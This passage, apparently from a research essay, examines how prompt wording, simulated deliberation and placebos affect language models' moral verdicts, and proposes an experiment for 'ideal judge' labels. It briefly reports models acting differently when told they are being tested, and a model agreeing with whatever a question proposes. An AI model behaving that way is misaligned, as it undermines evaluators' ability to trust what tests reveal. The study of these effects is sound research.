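However, most of the change in answers did not depend on hearing anyone else. In a control called the sealed monologue, each simulated citizen spoke the same number of times but saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups' final answers were nearly the same as after a discussion. Hearing the others had some effect, but beyond the noise it was equivalent to only about a third of a citizen changing answers in a group of six. Asking the question again without any speaking changed 16% of answers on average, so some of the change came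 from repetition.

When Jang and colleagues added a single line to the prompt reminding each simulated citizen of its starting position before its first turn, GPT-6-sol almost never changed sides, and the other models changed much less. In a related test with GPT-6-sol, simulated citizens who first argued for an assigned side never abandoned it. When the researchers hid these citizens' earlier statements from them before the final question, 47% changed sides.

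A designer who wants an ideal judge to reflect might write, "Your first impression was that Dana did wrong. Now reflect for as long as you need." Jang and colleagues' result suggests that the first sentence could largely cancel the effect of the second. Without the first sentence, the judge might change its verdict, but this would be weak evidence that reflection had uncovered a better reason.

The researchers also repeated the procedure with a real case, a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers gave each model 498 profiles of real survey respondents, matched to the panel on initial opinion, sex and age.

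Initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, and all six ended with a majority against. Qwen-3.8-flash's support fell from 89.0% to 61.4% after short summaries of both sides, then to 43.0% after discussion, or 48.6% when its simulated citizens wrote monologues instead. All the models could identify which side the real panel had taken, but giving the reactors a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel's result.

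The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the real session included expert presentations, questions and moderators, and because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. The mismatch does not prove that the models' final positions were wrong. The monologue control is more useful for judging the prompt because it compares a model with itself and shows how little of the change depended on an exchange of views.

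The stated source of an argument also mattered. Jang and colleagues gave the simulated citizens a statement against their current position and varied only the label saying who had made it. When the label attributed the statement to the citizen's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% changed sides, depending on the model. In every model, fewer changed sides when the statement was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. An ideal judge should give an argument the same weight whoever makes it, at least when the speaker's identity is not evidence for the claim.

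### Whether deliberation restores the default

Jang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), in which simulated partisans drifted towards the model's own position during debates. Discussion would have this effect if it simply wore away the personas, but some of the newer results go the other way. The table gives the average number of simulated citizens, out of six, who favoured position A after a discussion with GPT-4.1-mini. The second column converts the model's answers without a persona to the same scale.

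| Question | No persona | Group began all for A | Group began evenly split | Group began all for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate technology | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Education and care | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Housing | 0.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

On climate technology, the model by default (without a persona) almost always preferred renewable energy to recycling, but most of its simulated citizens ended up preferring recycling. On housing, the groups also ended far from the default, at about the same position wherever they had started. So when simulated citizens drift towards a particular answer, that answer isn't always the model's default. GPT-6-luna's groups did end at or near its default on education and care, so the pattern depends on the model and the question.

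These results are compatible with those of Fulay and colleagues. The trustee prompts asked about benefits instead of what a person would choose, which made the person's politics less relevant. Jang and colleagues' prompts still asked the simulated citizens which position they were closer to. The pull towards the default may come more from changing the question than from reflection.

### Irrelevant reading as a placebo

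The second comparison with a deliberative poll includes a placebo, which most experiments on moral prompts lack. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced material on five policy areas and discussed it. They gave five models the voters' demographic details and asked the same questions before and after a briefing.

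People and models differed most on five statements about supporters of the opposing party, such as that they don't know enough. After deliberating, people became slightly less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores usually meant more hostility.

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
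| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the policy briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as chess and the history of pasta, which give no reason to think better of political opponents. GPT-5.1 and Gemini still each shifted by −0.75, more than three times as far as people shifted after real deliberation.

If the averages cover the same questions, over half of Gemini's shift of −1.36 would have occurred with any briefing, and the policy content accounts for only −0.61. In GPT-5.1, the content accounts for +1.25, much more than the raw change of +0.50. Without the placebo, a researcher would have overestimated the effect of the information in Gemini and underestimated it in GPT-5.1.

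Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they did not run identical prompts repeatedly, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with no change in wording. The human participants also had no placebo condition, and their deliberation involved discussion as well as reading. Still, the result agrees with the experiment on irrelevant stories, in which even a neutral story could shift a verdict.

Wali and Tayyab also tried ways of making the models respond more like people. When Gemini was asked for step-by-step reasoning, its answers no longer moved in the opposite direction to people's on any statement, but the average change was still about 5.7 times as large as in people. Putting the persona before the briefing instead of after it had almost the same effect, with a change 5.6 times as large. Adding comments from other simulated participants brought GPT-5.1 closer to people, from +0.50 to +0.17,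 but increased Gemini's change to 18 times the human one. These exploratory tests don't support the idea that deliberation corrects different models in the same way.

### Groups that accept more harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied discussion of moral dilemmas, which are more directly about morality than opinions on policy are. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rated how acceptable an act was on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each case over six rounds, and then each copy gave a final rating in private.

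Groups were more willing than single models to accept harming one person to help several. The effect came from "personal" dilemmas, in which someone inflicts the harm directly, as in pushing a person off a footbridge. In these cases, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high after discussion. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to pull a lever. All six models shifted in the same direction on personal dilemmas, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

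An example conversation shows how this can happen. An enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children, and the parent must choose which one or lose both. The first copy rated making the choice at 2. The second praised its analysis, emphasized that the parent was acting under duress, and gave a 3. The first then moved to 4 and the second to 5, where both stayed. Each mostly elaborated on the other's reasons for leniency. Neither learned a new fact about the case or argued for returning to a lower rating.

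The prompts encouraged this by telling the copies that the goal was a group consensus and inviting them to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. The prompt for a single model asked only for a private argument and a rating. The groups also had other copies to talk to and several rounds of text, while the single model answered once. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test a model that reflected alone for six rounds. Jang and colleagues found that monologues moved opinions about as much as discussions did, so the extra rounds of reflection could account for much of the effect.

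Here, discussion moved verdicts away from the default, which is the single model's rating. The shift was consistent enough in direction that random drift is an unlikely explanation, but whether the new verdicts were better depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian might welcome the change, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means would object that the models spent six rounds encouraging each other to accept doing so.

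It is also unclear whether the groups reasoned in a more utilitarian way. Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of some acts with worse overall outcomes, which a utilitarian should reject. Human groups also accept more harm for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences, but their own analysis suggests that the reasons differ between models and include weaker attachment to moral rules.

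The study also bears on impartiality, because one of its questionnaires measures how far a model endorses equal concern for everyone, including strangers. But the reported results conflict. According to the text, discussion increased this endorsement across the models taken together, yet the estimates for individual models are negative for five of the six, and significantly so for GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ. By contrast, willingness to cause harm for a good end rose significantly in five of the six. Until someone resolves the conflict, we can't conclude from the study that discussion makes models more impartial.

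### Supplying information and naming criteria

No published experiment appears to have tested the phrases a designer would most naturally use, such as "fully informed" or "after long reflection". The closest evidence on the effect of information comes from *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which gave models dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision with and without the statement in 84% of 100 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87.8% of 98.

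Some of the remaining 12–16% may be noise, but additional facts can also be a good reason to change a verdict. This experiment stated the facts, so it can't show what describing the judge as informed would do, but the two approaches could be compared. If calling the judge fully informed changed about as many verdicts as stating the consequences did, in the same cases and the same direction, the phrase would probably be leading the model to work out the consequences itself.

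*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes closer to testing a description against neutral wording. Twelve models chose among four responses to a dilemma: the two original options, a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem. The main prompt told them to consider ethics, practical feasibility and how well each response resolved the conflict, while a neutral prompt named no criteria. All twelve chose the compromise or the reframing alternative less often with the neutral prompt.

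Different criteria also shifted the choices in different directions, so extra text alone can't explain the results. With a prompt about resolving conflict, all twelve models chose the two alternatives more often than with the neutral prompt, and eleven chose them more often than with the main prompt. With a prompt that mentioned only ethics, models chose compromises less often, and several chose reframed alternatives more often.

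But besides improving the conditions for judgment, these criteria can steer the verdict. "Resolve the conflict" comes close to telling the model to choose a compromise, while "be impartial" doesn't obviously favour Dana, her brother or her friend. If a designer describes the ideal judge as someone who reconciles people, the model will therefore probably split the blame more often, but this wouldn't show that an impartial and informed person would split it.

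## How to separate the effect of idealization from the effect of wording

It would not be hard to design an experiment that separates the effect of the conditions in an ideal-judge prompt from the effect of their wording, because researchers have already tried most of the experiment's parts on other tasks.

### Seven openings for the same case

Suppose only the opening of Dana's prompt changes, while the case, the question and the answer options stay the same. Every version leaves out "You are a wise judge of moral questions", because "wise" already implies good judgment.

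| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Placebo | "You sit in a hall of stone, you face the eastern hills, and you have heard the bells ring for the evening meal." |
| Impartial | "You have no stake in the outcome, you face the eastern hills, and you have heard the bells ring for the evening meal." |
| Informed | "You sit in a hall of stone, you know every relevant fact, and you have heard the bells ring for the evening meal." |
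| Unhurried | "You sit in a hall of stone, you face the eastern hills, and you have had as long as you need to reflect." |
| All three | "You have no stake in the outcome, you know every relevant fact, and you have had as long as you need to reflect." |
| Reversed | "You have a stake in the outcome, you know few relevant facts, and you have had almost no time in which to reflect." |

All six texts have 23 words, because the single-condition versions use clauses from the placebo in place of the other conditions. Comparing the plain prompt with the placebo gives the effect of adding any solemn opening. Comparing the placebo with the full list gives the effect of the conditions, and the single-condition versions show which condition is responsible. If only the full list changes the verdicts, the conditions may work only in combination, or the list as a whole may suggest a familiar wise character.

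The reversed version, which describes a hasty, partial and ill-informed judge, tests whether a model responds to the content of the description. If it does, this version should move verdicts in the opposite direction from the ideal-judge version. If both versions move verdicts the same way, the model is probably responding to something they share, such as the mere mention of a judge's qualities.

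### Writing a placebo

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) includes a placebo test from outside ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an investor with an assigned persona and mandate. One version repeated the mandate at every step, another inserted a notice of the same length saying the simulation was for research only, and a third added neither. The estimated probability of the intended persona was 87.3% with the mandate, 62.7% with the notice and 66.5% with neither. Since extra text of the same length had little effect, the increase came from the mandate's content.

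However, a dry notice would be a poor match for the tone of a solemn description of a judge. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found that unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen called an everyday act wrong by over 20 percentage points compared with no story, and by over 15 compared with a neutral one. A neutral placebo would have accounted for only a small part of that shift, so a researcher might have attributed the rest to the story's meaning when its mood was responsible.

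The hall of stone also sets a mood, and a model may associate it with a court or a monastery. *The Quine Test* (2026), which gives models written descriptions of themselves and of each other, guards against this by using unrelated texts in two styles. Some describe everyday scenes in sensory detail, and others explain physical processes, such as ocean currents, in the style of an encyclopedia.

A placebo can also contain the condition it is meant to leave out. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder against seeing false patterns with a placebo that tells the model to consider both groups and answer clearly. That placebo suits the paper's purpose, but in Dana's case, telling the model to "consider both sides" would be close to telling it to be impartial.

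Designers can also misjudge the other texts. In *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), a message meant to slightly raise 120 simulated people's trust in an institution lowered it, because the text described a problem, uncertainty and a passive institution. Similarly, "You have no stake in the outcome" could suggest a judge who doesn't care. Before running the experiment, the designer could ask people who have seen no verdicts whether each text describes a better judge, a worse one or neither.

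### When the opening changes the story

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy 40 supermarket products at various prices. When they raised a product's price, the model also assumed that competing products cost more and that it had paid more for that product last time. Its simulated demand rose with the price before falling, while demand among about 1,000 real people fell as the price rose.

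"You know every relevant fact" might likewise lead a model to assume that Dana's friend was in danger. The verdict would then change because the model was judging a different story. Researchers can easily check for such assumptions with Gui and Toubia's method. They ask the model to fill in a blank under each opening, such as whether the friend's life was at risk, and compare the answers with those under the placebo.

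Stating the missing fact in every version would hold the assumption constant but also draw attention to the fact. Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model how the experiment works, which improved its predictions of demand. That is risky for moral verdicts, since Chupilkin's models became much less likely to start a war when told in one sentence that they were being tested. Explaining the experiment also doesn't remove every bias. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, told GPT-4 that they had randomized the order and labels of its options, but its preferences for certain positions and labels barely changed.

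### Crossing the openings with other features

Each opening needs more than one paraphrase. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of prompts for grading conversations, answers and summaries. Annotators considered the versions largely equivalent, and people who graded with them agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts) of 0.80. For five models, the average kappa across versions was 0.40 in one part of the paper and 0.24 in another, compared with 0.89 when the same prompt ran five times. Pairs of prompts that were closer in meaning did not produce more agreement, so a designer can't use similarity to identify paraphrases that will preserve the verdicts.

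Those runs used a temperature near zero. At 0.7, agreement between repeated runs of an identical prompt had a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as when the wording changed, so each version of the prompt needs several runs.

Researchers also need to test every opening with both answer orders and both questions, "Was it permissible?" and "Was it wrong?" Suppose a model tends to answer "no" and a long opening weakens that tendency. If researchers ask only whether the act was permissible, the share of "permissible" verdicts will rise even though the model's view of Dana has not changed.

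Features of a prompt often interact like this. Brucks and Toubia used 32 versions of a prompt to ask GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third. GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time when the sets were labeled with letters and 73% of the time when they were labeled with symbols. Asking for a justification reduced the overall figure from 68% to 58%. If a researcher had varied one feature at a time, each result would have held only for the settings at which the other features were fixed.

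Five paraphrases of each of the six openings, plus the plain prompt, make 31 prompts. With two orders, two questions, four models from different families and ten runs, each case needs 31 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 4,960 verdicts. For 200 cases, that comes to 992,000 verdicts, fewer than Huang collected.

The runs should alternate between versions, so that any change in a provider's software affects all versions. Himmelreich also recommends recording the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI sends with each reply to identify the software configuration that produced it. Without the fingerprint, Himmelreich could only guess why GPT-4o's answers had changed within nine days.

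### An invented result

The figures in this example are invented. On one set of cases, the plain prompt gives 60% "permissible", and the paraphrases give these percentages:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 58 | 66 | 71 | 76 | 79 | 70 |
| Placebo | 59 | 65 | 68 | 71 | 77 | 68 |

Idealization makes the judge only 2 points more lenient than the placebos do. The judge is 10 points more lenient with the idealizing prompts than with the plain prompt, but the placebos alone account for 8 of those points. The idealizing paraphrases differ from each other by up to 21 points. A designer who used only the first would conclude that an ideal judge is slightly stricter than the default, while one who used only the fifth would conclude that it is 19 points more lenient.

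The 2-point difference is also uncertain. If the ten texts are unrelated, its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +13, so the conditions could have no effect or quite a large one. More runs of the same texts would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the wording.

The designer can get a more precise estimate by writing the texts in pairs, with each placebo copying the rhythm and tone of one idealizing text. If the columns of the table are such pairs, the differences are −1, 1, 3, 5 and 2, and the interval for their mean runs from about −1 to +5. To get the same precision with unrelated texts, the designer would need nearly 60 of each kind.

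### Effects that depend on the case

A small average effect can hide large ones. Impartiality should matter most when the judge has a stake, which the researcher can create by adding "Dana is your closest friend" or "Dana's brother is your closest friend". The impartiality condition then has to read "You give no weight to your own loyalties", because "You have no stake in the outcome" would contradict the added sentence. These shares of "permissible" verdicts are also invented:

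| Judge's stake | Placebo | Impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Friend of Dana | 80% | 66% |
| None | 62% | 62% |
| Friend of the brother | 44% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 62% |

The average doesn't change, but the gap between the two friends falls from 36 points to 8. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the condition had failed, even though an impartiality condition should narrow that gap.

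Adding "You know every relevant fact" should likewise matter most when the text omits a fact the model could supply, such as whether the brother could have taken a taxi, and much less once the text includes it.

Even the smaller gap between the two friends has more than one explanation. The verdicts moved towards 62%, the share for a judge with no stake. The model may have weighed both sides fairly, or the instruction may have led it to ignore the friendship and give its default verdict. The trustee experiment had the same ambiguity.

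To distinguish the two, a researcher needs cases where the default is partial. Dana could tell the story in half of the runs and her brother in the other half, with the same facts in both accounts. If the default favours whoever tells the story, a working impartiality condition should reduce that advantage, while a return to the default would leave it in place. The researcher doesn't need to know which verdict is correct, because the test only checks whether the same facts lead to the same verdict.

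### Averaging over forms of the question

A developer who wants one label per case still has to combine many verdicts. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed a method for this in a survey of 28 models that are now well out of date. They put 1,367 moral scenarios to each model in six forms. The model had to choose A or B, repeat the action it would take, or say whether it preferred one action to the other, each with the two actions in both orders. They then averaged the results:

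P(action) = Σ p(z) × P(action | form z)

Here p(z) is the weight of form z, and Scherrer and colleagues gave every form the same weight.

An average of 50% can come from a model that splits evenly under every form, or from one that chooses the action 90% of the time under three forms and 10% of the time under the other three. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish these cases with a consistency score, which is 1 minus the average divergence between each form's answers and the overall average. The first model scores 1 and the second about 0.47. A label of "50% permissible" describes the first model fairly well, but the second model's figure depends on which forms were in the set.

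Replies without a verdict also affect the average. If a model never gave a valid answer under some form, Scherrer and colleagues counted that form as 50%. A model that chose an action 90% of the time under four forms and refused under two would therefore average (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or about 77%, and its refusals would look like moral doubt. Huang suggests sending unclear replies for review instead of forcing them into a verdict.

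Brucks and Toubia show that averaging over prompt versions can remove a preference for an option's position or label. They had drawn the two sets at random, so an unbiased judge should have chosen each about half the time. The most biased single prompts always led to the same choice, but the majority answer over all 32 versions chose each set 50% of the time, for both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Where 32 versions are impractical, they advise balancing at least the order and the labels. They also point out that an unbiased answer can still be inaccurate, as a coin toss would be. In a separate test, averaging improved accuracy, which they could check against a rough measure of similarity between words, but there is no such measure for moral verdicts.

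*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends averaging over many prompts to measure a model's robustness, but comparing models by their best-performing prompts when developing an application. The second recommendation doesn't carry over to ideal judges, because without an answer key no prompt counts as best-performing. A designer who picks one anyway may be picking the verdicts that seem right.

### Limiting the designer's discretion

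Researchers who simulate survey respondents face a similar temptation. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires in 252 defensible ways, varying the model, its settings, and the personal details and number of questions in the prompt. Versions that matched people well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins also repeated part of a published study in 66 defensible ways, and the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

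Some conclusions can still hold when results vary widely. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, ran 600 combinations of prompt and model on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. Simulated partisans differed in a consistent direction in 95% of the combinations for two of the questions and 83% for the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variation in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%, but on the other two questions the model mattered most. A reader who sees the whole range can tell that the direction of the partisan difference is fairly secure but its size is not.

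Before collecting any verdicts for ideal-judge labels, the designer can fix the paraphrases, question forms, weights, models, number of runs and the rule for turning verdicts into a label. The rule might require 80% of all verdicts to agree, and the majority to be the same under every paraphrase, question, order and model family. Cases that fail receive no label, and each label comes with the lowest and highest share of verdicts supporting it across paraphrases. If the invented percentages for the ideal judge described a single case, the record would read "70% permissible, range 58% to 79%". That case would receive no label because 70% is below the 80% requirement, even though every paraphrase has a majority for "permissible".

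Running every paraphrase on every case takes a lot of compute. Subasic and colleagues also tried a selective method that used about twice the compute of a single prompt, instead of five times. They report that it achieved 86% of the robustness of combining all five prompts.

Withholding labels can distort the data used to train a second model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts of "no one at fault" were the most fragile, so a strict rule would probably remove many of them and leave too many quarrels in which someone was to blame. A model trained only on clear cases would also have little basis for judging hard ones. The developer should therefore report how many cases failed and which verdicts were most common among them.

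### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging over forms reduces errors that differ between forms, but not errors common to all of them. If every form raises the share of "permissible" verdicts by 10 points, the average will be 10 points too high whether there are five forms or 500. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes would cause such an error if every form asked whether the act was permissible. Also asking whether the act was impermissible would cancel the error, and asking for free-text answers would avoid it by giving the model no proposal to agree with. Neither method would remove a moral leaning that the model acquired in training.

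The forms may also all pose a different question from the one the designer cares about. Scherrer and colleagues used six forms, all about what the model would do or prefer rather than what is right. In experiments on reporting crimes, models could answer these two kinds of question differently, and averaging over the six forms would not reveal that difference.

The analyst also has to choose the question forms and decide how much weight each gets. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that different weights can lead to different conclusions. In Himmelreich's trolley test, for example, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time to "Should I?" and 99% of the time to "permissible?". If paraphrases of each question gave similar results, a set with three "should" questions and one "permissible" question would average about 35% "yes", and a set with the opposite proportions would average about 78%, even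 if both sets had perfectly balanced orders and labels.

A designer who fixes the set of wordings before seeing the results could still choose ones that favour one verdict, if they already know how the model tends to respond. It would be safer to have other people write a large pool of paraphrases and to draw the set from it at random.

A designer who draws paraphrases at random still chooses which conditions they express. Five paraphrases of "impartial, informed and unhurried" all leave out benevolence, so averaging the verdicts they produce doesn't indicate what a benevolent judge would decide about Dana.
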